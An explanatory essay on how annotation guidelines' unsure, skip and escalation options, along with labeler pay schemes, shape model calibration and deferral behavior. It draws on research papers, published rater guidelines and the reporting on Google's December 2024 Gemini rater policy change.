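# How Labelers' Unsure, Skip and Escalate Choices Shape What AI Models Defer On

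## What labelers' doubts have to do with a model's doubts

Machine-learning systems that sort or rate items or answer questions usually learn from labeled examples. A labeler is a person, or an AI model working in a person's place, who assigns a label, rating or preference to each item of training data, such as whether a post breaks the rules, whether a scan shows a tumor, or which of two answers is better. When an item is hard to judge, many labeling schemes let the labeler mark it "unsure", skip it, or escalate it to someone with more knowledge or authority. A scheme without these options is called forced choice.

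The model trained on those labels will also get hard items, and it can decide them anyway, decline to answer, or hand them to someone. Training on cautious labelers' work sometimes makes the model cautious too, but that depends on several steps in between, most of which are easy to get wrong.

Suppose a team labels posts on a social platform as allowed or forbidden and can send them to experts on the rules for review. A wrong decision costs four times as much as an expert review, so a labeler who is less than 75% sure of a post should send it to an expert. Later, a model will take over part of the queue. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) used the same four-to-one ratio to test language models on recorded human decisions, including whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic.

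### From a label to a probability

A training example pairs an item, described in numbers, with a label, which is the training target. In the example that Schuster (2024) works through in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, the item is two measurements of a tumor, (0.17, 152), and the label is "malignant". Training searches a family of candidate functions for the one that fits the targets best, as measured by a loss function. The simplest loss function assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, and training looks for the function with the lowest total. None of this records how the labeler arrived at the label, so a "forbidden" chosen in half a second is the same target as one chosen after two minutes of wavering.

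Most classifiers produce a probability for each possible label, and the highest one serves as the model's confidence. In a neural network, the last step is usually the softmax, a formula that turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Raw scores of 2 for "forbidden" and 0 for "allowed" become 0.88 and 0.12. The training loss is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If the label is "forbidden", an output of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51, an output of 0.88 gives 0.13, and an output of 0.99 gives 0.01. More confidence in the label always lowers the loss, so a network that already classifies nearly all its training items correctly can still reduce its loss by raising its probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offered this as part of the reason why the networks of that time were overconfident.

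A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, it gets 80 right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured overconfidence as mean confidence minus accuracy. The 11 language models they tested, released in 2024 and 2025, stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

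Results varied a good deal around that average. On the hardest questions of a test about human lifespans, the models' stated probability was 34.2% where the true probability was 9.6%, while on easier science and reading questions nearly all of them were underconfident. This is the reverse of what the moderation team needs, since the hard posts are the ones where a handover depends on the model's confidence. Newer models do better in some cases. On a test of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an error of 0.008 for GPT-5.2 at its highest confidence level, against 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, though none of the models was well calibrated across all levels.

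(Calibration alone isn't enough, either. A model that puts 0.8 on every post and is right about 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is no help at all in choosing which posts to hand over.)

### Keeping the doubt in the target

Suppose five labelers judge a post, and three choose "forbidden" while two choose "allowed". A majority vote turns this into the single target "forbidden". A soft label keeps the split, so the loss weights "forbidden" by 0.6 and "allowed" by 0.4. The loss is then lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.6, and it rises to 1.85 if the model gives 0.99.

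This comparison assumes that the vote share is a fair estimate of the chance of being right, which may not hold, since a majority can misread a rule together. A model that outputs 0.6 sends the post to an expert, which costs one review. A model that learned from the majority vote outputs 0.95 and decides without an expert. It has a 40% chance of making an error that costs as much as four reviews, so its expected cost is 1.6 reviews.

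The experiments mostly favor soft labels. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on three datasets with each kind of target. Soft labels cut the distance between the model's probabilities and the labelers' by 32% on average. Accuracy rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on one dataset and barely changed on the other two. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), calibration error was 0.019 with soft labels and 0.082 with the majority vote. Training on single hard labels that together followed the labelers' distribution also gave 0.019, so a team can keep the votes separate instead of averaging them, as long as it doesn't reduce them to the majority vote.

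Disagreement among labelers is different from doubt within a labeler. Five people can each be certain and split three to two, or all five can be unsure and choose the same label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected data on both for *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They showed images of handwritten and synthetic digits to 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The soft labels counted an "unsure" as half a "yes". Training a small network on soft labels instead of majority labels lowered its confidence mainly on the digits that people disputed. The average probability it gave the target digit was 0.61 instead of 0.73 on disputed synthetic digits, and 0.89 instead of 0.92 on digits that nobody disputed.

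This is about the most direct evidence that labelers' doubts can become a model's doubts, but it comes from digits and small networks. The result was weaker for hate speech, which is much closer to the moderation team's work. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained a larger language model on about 42,000 posts with one to five labels each. Soft labels improved calibration slightly, but the model's confidence stayed high on many posts that had divided the labelers. Khurana and colleagues suspect that so few votes per post are too small a sample of the crowd. The digit study needed only about six labelers per image, perhaps because the "unsure" answers made each response more informative than a vote alone, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

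### What each way out leaves behind

For anyone who trains a model, the options differ chiefly in what remains in the dataset afterwards.

| Labeler's choice | What the dataset holds | What ordinary training makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | The item with a mark of doubt | Depends on how the team turns the mark into a target |
| Skip | A gap where this labeler's label would be | Nothing, if no one else labels the item |
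| Escalation | The item with someone else's answer | A firm label like any other |
| Forced choice | The item with the labeler's best guess | A firm label like any other |

One project may use the unsure, skip and escalate options together. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) had labelers check how research papers describe their training data. Under its instructions, they could always answer "unsure", were asked to flag complicated cases for discussion, and were to skip papers of more than 50 pages.

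Missing labels can indicate which items a model is uncertain about. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) describes a dataset of consumer complaints that labelers sorted into six categories, with "Unknown" wherever a labeler gave no label. In *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026) took the 2,999 complaints that all ten labelers had seen and ranked them by how uncertain a classifier was about each. Labelers answered 97.2% of the time on the tenth with the least classifier uncertainty and 82.7% on the tenth with the most. Deleting the unlabeled rows before training removes this pattern and leaves a dataset that is easier than real-world data.

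Gaps in the labels also have different causes. *Eigenmood Space* (2026) used a language model to label verses of Persian poetry for psychological themes. The model could abstain, and the researchers stored each abstention in a separate field with a note. About three quarters of the notes recorded that the verse held no clear psychological signal. Another 305 abstentions were technical failures, in which the software gave up after five attempts to get a readable reply. Without the notes, no one could tell these failures from abstentions caused by doubt.

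Escalation replaces a labeler's doubt with an expert's answer, which is usually better than the one the labeler would have given. When an expert rules that a borderline post is forbidden, the post enters the training set with a label as definite as the one on blatant spam. The fact that the labeler couldn't decide is lost unless the team keeps a separate record of who escalated which posts to whom.

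### Declining and handing over

A model, like a labeler, can abstain or defer. Abstaining means not answering, regardless of who or what handles the item next. For chat models, the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) counts several behaviors as abstention, from a plain "I don't know" to a cautious reply with a disclaimer. Deferring means handing the item to a particular person or system, so it matters how good the recipient is.

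Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind. Its own low confidence on those cases is a reason to abstain, but if the doctor who takes over is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's unreliable prediction. Methods of learning to defer train a model to account for how well the person taking over would do.

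Labelers' skips and escalations closely resemble a model's abstentions and deferrals, but the model can't learn from these choices unless its training data includes them. If the moderation team escalates a tenth of its posts and keeps only the experts' answers, the model trains on many difficult posts but no examples of escalation.

### Two jobs for the same button

Teams let labelers choose unsure, skip or escalate for two purposes, and seldom say which. One is to keep bad labels out of the data by giving labelers an alternative to guessing. The other is to teach the model when not to decide.

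An unsure button catches only the errors that a labeler suspects, so it misses the ones made with confidence. The same is true when the labeler is an AI. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a study of language models that graded answers to medical questions, notes that a wrong but definite label gives no signal to send the case to a physician. A high rate of abstention doesn't prove much either, because the rater may be abstaining on cases it would have graded correctly.

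Items that are hard for the machine are often easy for people, and the reverse. Schuster raises this as an objection to the obvious way of teaching the model, which is to treat "unsure" as a third label beside "allowed" and "forbidden" and train on it like any other class. A labeler may need only a second to judge a sarcastic post that the classifier gets wrong. Labelers may disagree about a post that depends on a disputed clause in the rules, while the classifier would predict the experts' ruling quite well from similar cases. Labelers' doubts are evidence about the labelers, and they are useful for training the model to the extent that both find the same posts hard. A team can measure that overlap but shouldn't assume it.

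A model can also learn to abstain from data with no "unsure" labels. Every item keeps a firm label, and the loss function adds abstaining as a third answer with a fixed penalty, say 0.2 when the penalty for an error is 1. The model then learns to abstain on items where its expected penalty for answering is higher than that. To learn which items those are, it needs hard examples with reliable labels, and skipping removes hard examples. So a team that cleans its data by letting labelers skip could end up with fewer bad labels but a model trained on few difficult posts. This is an inference from how the loss works, and the size of the effect will vary by dataset. Escalation avoids the problem but requires a review of each escalated post.

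Neither method covers posts unlike anything in the training set, such as those with new slang or a new kind of scam. Labelers never saw such posts, so they could not have had doubts about them.

### The chain from guideline to behavior

Five links connect a labeler's hesitation to a model's deferral: the written guideline, the labeler's choice, the stored record, the training objective and the model's behavior. Information can be lost or distorted at each link.

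Labelers' doubts go unrecorded when a guideline forces them to choose an answer. If the guideline allows "unsure" without saying how unsure they must be, each labeler sets their own threshold. These thresholds vary, and the ten people who read the same complaints answered anywhere from about 75% to 97% of them. Doubts can also be lost in how answers are stored. Pavlovic and colleagues converted each labeler's answers into shares that add up to one, so a person who was unsure about "7" and rejected every other digit was recorded as fully supporting "7", just like a person who was certain. The training objective can then remove any remaining doubt, as a majority vote does.

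The last link can fail even when all the others hold, because a model's confidence doesn't determine whether it defers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction tool was for each case and recorded when the models handed the case to a human. They estimate that GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when the tool's accuracy was 91%, while GPT-5-mini, from the same family, did so at 53%. Given the moderation team's costs, a model should escalate when accuracy is below 75%, so GPT-5-nano would overwhelm the experts with escalations and GPT-5-mini would decide posts it should have escalated.

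## Choosing which options to offer, and what published guidelines say

The options a guideline should offer depend on why a labeler might not decide, because the reason determines who could settle the case and what a model should learn from it. The main reasons are that the item is ambiguous, the labeler lacks the knowledge to judge it, information is missing, the rules don't cover the case, or the content is distressing.

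### Five reasons for not deciding

On the moderation team's platform, a post like "see you tomorrow, you'll be sorry" may be a threat or a joke between friends. If the labeler has already seen the whole conversation, escalating the post to an expert would only produce another guess. The unsure option fits here, ideally with a field for which way the labeler leans. It keeps the post in the dataset and lets the team train on a soft label, whereas a skip would remove a hard example.

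When a labeler doesn't know a regional slang word for a drug, escalation is the right choice because someone who speaks the dialect might find the post clear. Skipping also works if the software then sends the post to someone with the right knowledge. "Unsure" is a poor fit because it records one person's ignorance as if the post itself were ambiguous. A model trained on many such marks would learn to defer on posts in that slang, when labels from people who know it could have taught the model to decide them.

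When a picture in a post doesn't load, labelers can skip the post so that someone can repair the link and return it to the queue. A post that replies to a comment that no longer exists is harder to handle, because the comment can't be restored. If the model will also get posts with missing context, the team should keep the post and mark it unsure, since the model will have to handle the same gaps.

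Now suppose the rules forbid selling weapons, and a post gives away a file for 3D-printing a gun part. The labeler understands the post, but nobody has decided whether giving away a file counts as selling a weapon. The labeler should escalate it to someone who can change the rules, not to a gun expert. The team should then add the answer to the guideline and recheck similar posts that other labelers have already decided in their own way. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* reports that its labelers were told odd cases might force the team to redefine its instructions.

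A labeler who can't watch another video of a beating is distressed, but usually knows that the video breaks the rules. Labelers should be able to skip such videos without giving a reason, and someone who has agreed to view this material should then label them. If the only way to avoid a video is an "unsure" button, the training data will mark some of the most blatant violations as uncertain. If nobody labels the skipped videos, the model will train on too few of them.

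Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make a related distinction between gaps in the instructions, which they call ambiguity, and gaps in the data, which they call impossibility. In their terms, the gun-part post is a case of ambiguity and the possible threat is a case of impossibility, though the threat is ambiguous in the everyday sense. They base the distinction on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on labeling projects. Both gaps make labelers disagree, so a team can't tell them apart by looking only at agreement. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions or categories for the first kind of gap, and processing the data again or filtering items out for the second.

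Filtering suits a team that only wants clean labels, but not one that wants its model to hand over posts with too little information.

### What one button loses

Suppose labelers have a single "can't decide" button and press it on 100 posts. In 35 cases they lacked knowledge, 30 posts were ambiguous, 15 had something missing, 10 fell outside the rules and 10 were distressing. These numbers are made up, but whatever the mix, the button records the same response for every reason.

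If the team sends all 100 posts to its experts on the rules, it pays for 100 reviews. The experts can settle the 10 posts that the rules don't cover. They can also rule on the 30 ambiguous ones, but without knowing much more than the labelers did. They can't see the missing pictures, and they may not understand the slang either. The team might instead use the button presses as training examples of posts to hand over. Then 15 of the examples are posts with missing content, 10 are blatant violence, and 35 are posts that depend on something the labelers on shift happened not to know.

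More expert time won't recover the lost reasons, because nobody recorded them. Asking the labeler to pick a reason code takes a few seconds when the reason is still fresh. For the moderation team, the guideline entry could look like this:

> If you are less than 75% sure whether a post is allowed, don't guess. Choose the code that fits best. You may use DISTRESS however sure you are.

| Code | Use it when | What you do | What happens next |
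|---|---|---|---|
| TWO READINGS | You have seen everything, and the post could still be allowed or forbidden | Mark it unsure and choose the likelier answer | Your answer stands for now, with the doubt on record |
| KNOWLEDGE | The post needs a language or subject you don't know | Escalate and name the subject | Someone who knows the subject decides |
| MISSING | A picture, link or earlier message won't load | Reload once, then skip | A technician repairs the post and returns it to the queue |
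| RULES | You understand the post, but no rule covers it or two rules conflict | Escalate and name the nearest rule | A rules expert decides and updates the guideline |
| DISTRESS | You would rather not view the post | Skip, with no explanation | Someone who has agreed to view such posts decides |

> Don't use a code just because a post is spam or offensive. If you know which rule it breaks, label it forbidden.

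TWO READINGS is the only code that doesn't route a doubtful post to someone else. The team's 75% threshold rests on the assumption that expert review prevents the error, which may not hold when the post itself is ambiguous. A team whose experts reliably settle such posts should escalate them too.

The codes are self-reports and can be wrong. A labeler may choose RULES because they have forgotten a rule, or TWO READINGS because they missed a cultural reference that would have settled the post's meaning. Whoever handles the post next should be able to correct the code, and the dataset should store the code separately from the label so that the team can later decide which codes to train on.

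### What published guidelines offer

Yan (2023), in *How to Write Data Labeling/Annotation Guidelines*, recommends telling labelers what to do when they can't perform a task, and giving them an "Unsure" label or a way to release the task so they don't have to force a judgment. Published guidelines vary widely in how far they do this.

Google's guidelines for raters, the people who rate its search results, come fairly close to the table above. Google (2025) gives raters a red button, "Report a Problem / Release this Task", which opens a menu of reasons. The examples for one reason, "lack expertise", include queries about secretion of the hormone cortisol and about a Minecraft add-on, so expertise covers hobbies as well as science. Another reason, "technical problem", is for results that show question marks where text should be. Raters who aren't sure which reason applies can pick the closest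 one or ask their employer.

Google also tells raters to release a task if the results still won't load after a few refreshes. They shouldn't release it if the page reports that one side of a comparison produced no results, presumably because Google wants to know when that happens.

These release rules have been stable. Google (2024) used the same wording, and the September 2025 revision only made minor clarifications, added examples and fixed typos, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025).

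Where its criteria have gaps, Google instead asks raters to use their judgment, a phrase that Yan counted 19 times. In some places it supplies a default answer. For example, raters in countries where English isn't the main language should assume, when in doubt, that users want results in their own language. A default keeps ratings consistent, but it leaves no record that the rater was in doubt.

OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had a Skip button next to Submit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI asked roughly 40 contractors to infer what the user wanted and to "skip inputs where the task is very unclear". They could also escalate informally by asking the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Even so, 7.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model are marked as ambiguous in the project's records.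 The training loss didn't use that mark, only the labelers' comparisons of answers.

In its final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers to count it as helpful when a model responded to a very confusing instruction by asking for clarification. The skip rule may have removed the best training prompts for teaching that behavior, though this is an inference that the paper doesn't test.

OpenAI also dealt with one kind of doubt by changing the question. Labelers first had to judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", which required too much speculation about how someone would use it. OpenAI replaced this with questions about things labelers could see in the text, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. If most labelers are unsure about the same question, rewriting it may help more than adding another response option.

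OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, applied a stricter rule to facts. LAION, the non-profit behind the project, told volunteers in *Classifying an assistant reply* to skip a reply if they couldn't determine whether it was factually accurate. It also told them not to skip a label just because the reply was spam, since every label can help the model improve. This distinction is useful because bad replies are often easy to judge. But the rule about facts probably means that replies full of hard-to-check claims get fewer ratings than chatty ones, unless enough volunteers know the subject.

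### Doubt on a preference scale

Labelers who compare two chatbot answers often cannot record a tie or say that they are unsure. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets seldom let labelers express indifference, because it seems to convey nothing useful about the two answers.

Under Lambert's (2023) *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, labelers rate each pair of answers from 1 to 8. If they don't know the topic, they can do some light research or skip the task. Labelers who think the answers are equally good must pick 4 or 5, each of which counts as a slight preference. Lambert based the instructions partly on OpenAI's for InstructGPT, whose labeling interface encouraged ties.

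For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), labelers had to choose one of two answers and then grade their preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/ unsure". That last level covers both not knowing which answer is better and judging them about equal. A labeler who has no idea which of two recommended doses of a medicine is right will choose the same level as one who is certain that the difference between two nearly identical answers doesn't matter. The dataset therefore doesn't show which pairs need a doctor's review.

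In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta renamed the lowest level "marginally better" and dropped the word "unsure". Doubtful labelers still had to choose a level, and if they chose a low one, the pair was left out of training. Meta used only pairs with one of the two strongest grades and discarded those with similar answers. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) kept near-ties in its training data. Its labelers chose "slightly better" when two answers differed only marginally, for example in punctuation. These choices made up about 18% of the preferences, and the researchers treated them the same as clearer ones in training.

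*Project Omni*, an undated set of public instructions for rating conversations with chatbot characters, has five reason codes for rejecting a task: the labeler doesn't see two valid answers, can't understand the character description or other instructions, finds sensitive content in both answers, finds personal data in both, or has some other reason. Labelers should mark an answer in the wrong language as bad rather than reject it. The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* mentions a project codenamed Omni for Meta's AI Studio, but the shared name doesn't prove that these are its instructions.

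One of the Omni rules may defeat its purpose, which is to make offensive material count against the model. If only one answer contains such material, the labeler should choose the other, provided it isn't bad. If both contain it, the labeler can reject the task. Rating the pair "Both A and B are bad", an option already in the instructions, would have kept that failure in the data.

### The Gemini change of December 2024

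In December 2024, Google changed how raters of its Gemini chatbot should handle prompts beyond their expertise. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. TechCrunch saw the internal guidance, and other outlets reported on it, including Engadget in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*.

Under the old rule, raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" skipped the task. For example, a rater with no scientific background could skip a specialized question about cardiology (Techzine, *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*). The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area.

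Google stopped letting raters skip prompts for lack of knowledge. They could still skip a prompt only if essential material was missing, such as the full prompt or response, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

Engadget quotes one rater who objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". That is a good argument if GlobalLogic did pass skipped prompts to someone better, but the news coverage doesn't establish that it did. If nobody picked them up, the old rule left gaps in the subjects where Gemini's errors are hardest to spot.

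Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters judge style and format as well as content, in a statement quoted by Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). McNamara said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems are working. Google also told Engadget that the new wording needn't affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to rate only the parts they understood.

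Whether that defense works depends on the rating form. If format and accuracy have separate scores, and a rater can leave accuracy blank, the new rule preserves useful information that would be lost if the rater skipped the task. If there is one overall score, a rater who can't judge a cardiology answer may reward it for being well written. The note helps only if someone uses it to set aside or discount that score, and Google didn't explain in its replies what happens to the notes. The phrase "not directly" also leaves room for indirect influence, because a company that measures its models with these ratings may well use the results when it chooses which version to release.

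Later accounts from raters fit poorly with Google's description. In September 2025 the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's investigation, based on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom the article quotes, reproduced it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater had recently received a question on astrophysics and another on math, with instructions to check the accuracy, despite having "no knowledge" of either subject. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she was not an expert on the subject.

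The exception for harmful content may not have protected everyone either. Rachael Sawyer, a rater who came to work exclusively on violent and sexual material, told the Guardian that nobody had asked her to sign a consent form during onboarding. These accounts come from a few people in a workforce of well over a thousand, so they don't show how often such cases occurred. In its statement to the Guardian, Google again said that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms or models.

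No published measurement shows how the change affected Gemini. A test would need ratings of the same specialist prompts under both rules, plus experts' ratings to compare them with. Google could run this test, but outsiders don't have the data.

### How teams treat doubtful items in practice

Even when a guideline offers the right options, later steps can remove evidence of doubt from the data. One GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that when raters disagreed, they met to reach consensus, and "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". The dataset then contains two matching ratings, which look more reliable than the original disagreement.

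Harvey and colleagues' interviews from November and December 2025 cover such decisions in more detail, though mostly in research projects. All ten participants had labeled data, and nine had managed labeling. Seven mentioned instructions that didn't make clear which label to use, while only two mentioned items that didn't contain enough information.

Teams can create the second problem themselves. One participant had crowdworkers judge how clear websites' terms of service were. Stripping out the page code made the text easier to read, but it risked removing bold type and font sizes that may affect how clear a document is, and an "unsure" option could not have restored them.

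Changing the scheme to remove a doubt can also lose information. Another team labeled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as remarks that sexualized a woman. Lawyers and witnesses kept interrupting each other, and labelers didn't know whether to count a broken-up exchange once or three times. The team decided to label longer stretches of text, expecting labelers to agree more. But it could no longer count repetitions, and the participant pointed out that hearing a claim five times affects people more than hearing it once.

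Doubts that remain after labeling may be lost when the team chooses its final labels. Three participants believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but their later work required a single answer for each one.

Showing the same labeler the same item again some time later is an inexpensive check that could help teams find out why labelers disagree. Labelers who give the same answer twice but disagree with each other probably hold different views, while a labeler who changes their answer was more likely careless or unsure. Few teams do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research reported such a check. One of their participants doubted that anyone had ever done it.

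Managers often treat any disagreement as the labelers' mistake. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many labelers' work and refusing to pay them. Harvey and colleagues object to this as a labor practice, and add that it can't fix unclear instructions or items with too little information. Rejecting work over disagreement also gives labelers a reason to choose the answer they expect others to choose, even where the guideline lets them say they don't know.

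## When a labeler should stop deciding, and how pay affects it

A labeler who knows which reason code fits a post still has to judge whether they are unsure enough to use it. The moderation team sets the threshold at 75% confidence, based on the costs of errors and reviews. Whether labelers follow it depends a good deal on what they earn for an answer, a skip and a mistake.

### Deriving the threshold

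Call the labeler's probability of being right p. A labeler who decides alone makes an error with probability 1 − p, so deciding costs (1 − p) × (cost of an error) on average. Passing the post on costs one review. Passing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × (cost of an error) > cost of a review,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. For the moderation team, an error costs as much as four reviews, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A labeler who is 90% sure should decide, because the expected cost of an error is only 0.4 reviews.

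The engineer C. K. Chow derived this rule for machines that read printed characters, in papers published in 1957 and 1970, and it is still called Chow's reject rule. The machine rejects an item when no label's probability reaches the threshold. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of items.

The simple version assumes that the expert is always right. If experts get 10% of the escalated posts wrong, the threshold drops by 0.10, to 0.65. A review is never worthwhile when an expert would do no better than the labeler, as with many posts under the TWO READINGS code.

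It also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose instead that leaving up a real threat is ten times as bad as having to do an extra review, and removing a harmless post is twice as bad. Then a labeler should be at least 90% sure before allowing a post but only 50% sure before forbidding it, so the team's guideline needs two numbers. The labeler should escalate when the chance that the post breaks the rules is between 10% and 50%.

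### When labelers set their own thresholds

The instruction "Escalate if unsure" leaves each labeler to decide what "unsure" means. To see the effect, suppose labelers review 1,000 posts with well-calibrated confidence spread evenly from 50% to 100%.

| Labeler's private threshold | Posts escalated | Errors on the rest | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |
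| 60% | 200 | 160 | 840 |
| 75% | 500 | 62.5 | 750 |
| 90% | 800 | 10 | 840 |

A bold labeler and a cautious one both cost the team 12% more than one who uses the right threshold. That is bearable. The damage to the records may be worse, because a post that both labelers are 80% sure about gets a firm label from one and an escalation from the other. If the cautious labeler happens to handle most of the posts in Portuguese, a model trained on the escalations could learn to hand over Portuguese posts in general. This is an inference, but thresholds do vary, as they did among the readers of consumer complaints in the first section. (Language models have private thresholds too, which matters once they act as agents.)

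Putting a number in the guideline helps only if labelers can roughly estimate how likely they are to be right. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) prefer a few coarse levels such as "moderately sure" to exact probabilities, partly because people are more consistent at comparing things than at putting numbers on them. The moderation team could phrase its threshold as the question "If you decided four posts like this one, would you expect to get more than one wrong?"

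### When an unsure option saves money

Suppose the team has no experts to spare, so it pays several ordinary labelers per post and takes a majority vote. When a labeler declines, the team still pays for the response but gets no label. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, worked out when an option to decline is worth that cost. Their "unsure" option works like a skip, because a labeler who uses it adds nothing to the vote.

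They ask how many responses a team must buy before the majority is very likely to be right. If everyone answers, the leading term is

1/(2m − 1)²,

where m is the labelers' mean accuracy. A labeler with accuracy m votes for the truth with probability m and against it with probability 1 − m, so each vote adds 2m − 1 to the truth's lead on average. That lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, while random scatter grows only with its square root, which is where the square in the formula comes from.

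If only the share q of labelers with accuracy at least T answer, the leading term becomes

1/((2T − 1)² q).

Each answer is now better, but the team has to buy 1/q responses to get each one. This tradeoff can turn out quite differently for two crowds with the same mean accuracy of 0.75.

| Crowd, in equal parts | Everyone answers | Only the better half answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies 0.55 and 0.95 | 1/0.5² = 4.0 | 1/(0.9² × 0.5) ≈ 2.5 |
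| Accuracies 0.70 and 0.80 | 1/0.5² = 4.0 | 1/(0.6² × 0.5) ≈ 5.6 |

In the first crowd, half the labelers do little better than chance, so the team saves money by paying them to skip. In the second, the weaker half know nearly as much as the stronger half, so having them skip loses useful votes. When mean accuracy is 0.75 and half the crowd answers, the skip option starts to save money once those who answer are right more than about 85% of the time.

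These terms leave out sizable constants, but they correctly predict whether the error rises or falls in each crowd when only the better half answer. For ten responses, with a coin toss to break ties, the exact error is 4.9% in either crowd when everyone answers. When only the better half answer, it falls to 0.6% in the first crowd and rises to 7.6% in the second. With the constants restored, Ding and Zhou's formulas for the first crowd guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 32 responses if everyone answers, and with 46 if only the better half do. Both figures are loose upper bounds on the number of responses needed, so the lower one doesn't mean that having everyone answer is better.

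Ding and Zhou also prove that the case for the option gets stronger as labelers' accuracies spread further apart. A team that has measured its labelers on posts with known answers can calculate this spread before deciding whether to offer the option.

All of this assumes that the less accurate labelers are the ones who decline. Labelers don't know their own accuracy and have to go by confidence. If the weaker half of the first crowd are just as ready to answer as the stronger half, those who answer have a mean accuracy of 0.75, only half the responses contain a label, and the leading term is 1/(0.5² × 0.5) = 8. The option to decline then doubles the cost. Ding and Zhou assume that confidence and ability go together, and suggest first screening out the weakest labelers with a few items whose answers the team knows. Their experiments used simulated labelers, so they built in the link between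 confidence and ability themselves.

Their model also treats every item as equally hard, so it shows who should answer but is less useful for deciding which posts they should leave alone. Its threshold also serves a different purpose from the 75% in the guideline. A labeler who is 70% sure of a post should escalate it if their answer will be final, but if their answer will be one of nine votes, the team may well want it.

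### Why pay per item rewards guessing

Suppose labelers earn five cents for each post they label and nothing for a skip. A labeler who can't read a post at all can still earn five cents by tossing a coin to choose the label. Following the threshold in the guideline only lowers their income.

*Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (Li, Vempaty and colleagues, 2016) calls workers who respond to this incentive "greedy". Its example of an honest skip is an Italian speaker transcribing Hindi sounds. Hindi distinguishes consonants with a puff of air from those without one, but Italian doesn't, so the worker may be unable to hear the difference. The worker should skip the question about the puff of air but can still answer others about the same sound.

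Greedy workers also undermine a sensible way of using skips to weight answers. Li and colleagues calculate that if everyone is honest, someone who answers more questions probably knows more, so their answers should get more weight. The weight is 1/μⁿ, where μ is the mean accuracy of the answers given and n is the number of questions the person answered. At a mean accuracy of 0.8, a worker who answered one question of five gets a weight of 1.25, and one who answered all five gets 3.05. Greedy workers always answer all five, so they get the highest weight. Li and colleagues therefore consider discarding the answers of everyone who never skips, and give an algorithm that switches to this method when it estimates that enough of the crowd is greedy. This method also discards the answers of anyone who knew them all.

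Paying the same five cents for a skip creates the opposite problem, because labelers then earn money fastest by skipping everything. Ding and Zhou propose paying 1 unit for a label that matches the majority, 0 for one that doesn't, and an amount in between, T, for "unsure". If T is 0.75, a labeler who expects to match the majority 80% of the time earns 0.80 on average by answering and 0.75 by declining, so they answer. At 70%, they decline. Because pay depends on matching the majority, a labeler who knows a slang word that the others don't loses money by labeling it correctly.

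Hourly pay removes the direct reward for guessing, but a quota can restore it. If labelers must finish 400 posts a shift, and escalating takes longer than labeling because they have to name a rule, each escalation puts them further behind. A cap on escalations has a similar effect. In the example of 1,000 posts, labelers with a 75% threshold would escalate 500. If the team allows only 100, they can escalate only the posts they are less than 55% sure of, and the total burden, measured in reviews, rises from 750 to 910. The dataset also gains 400 firm labels on posts that labelers were only 55% to 75% sure of. These figures come from the same formula, not from an experiment.

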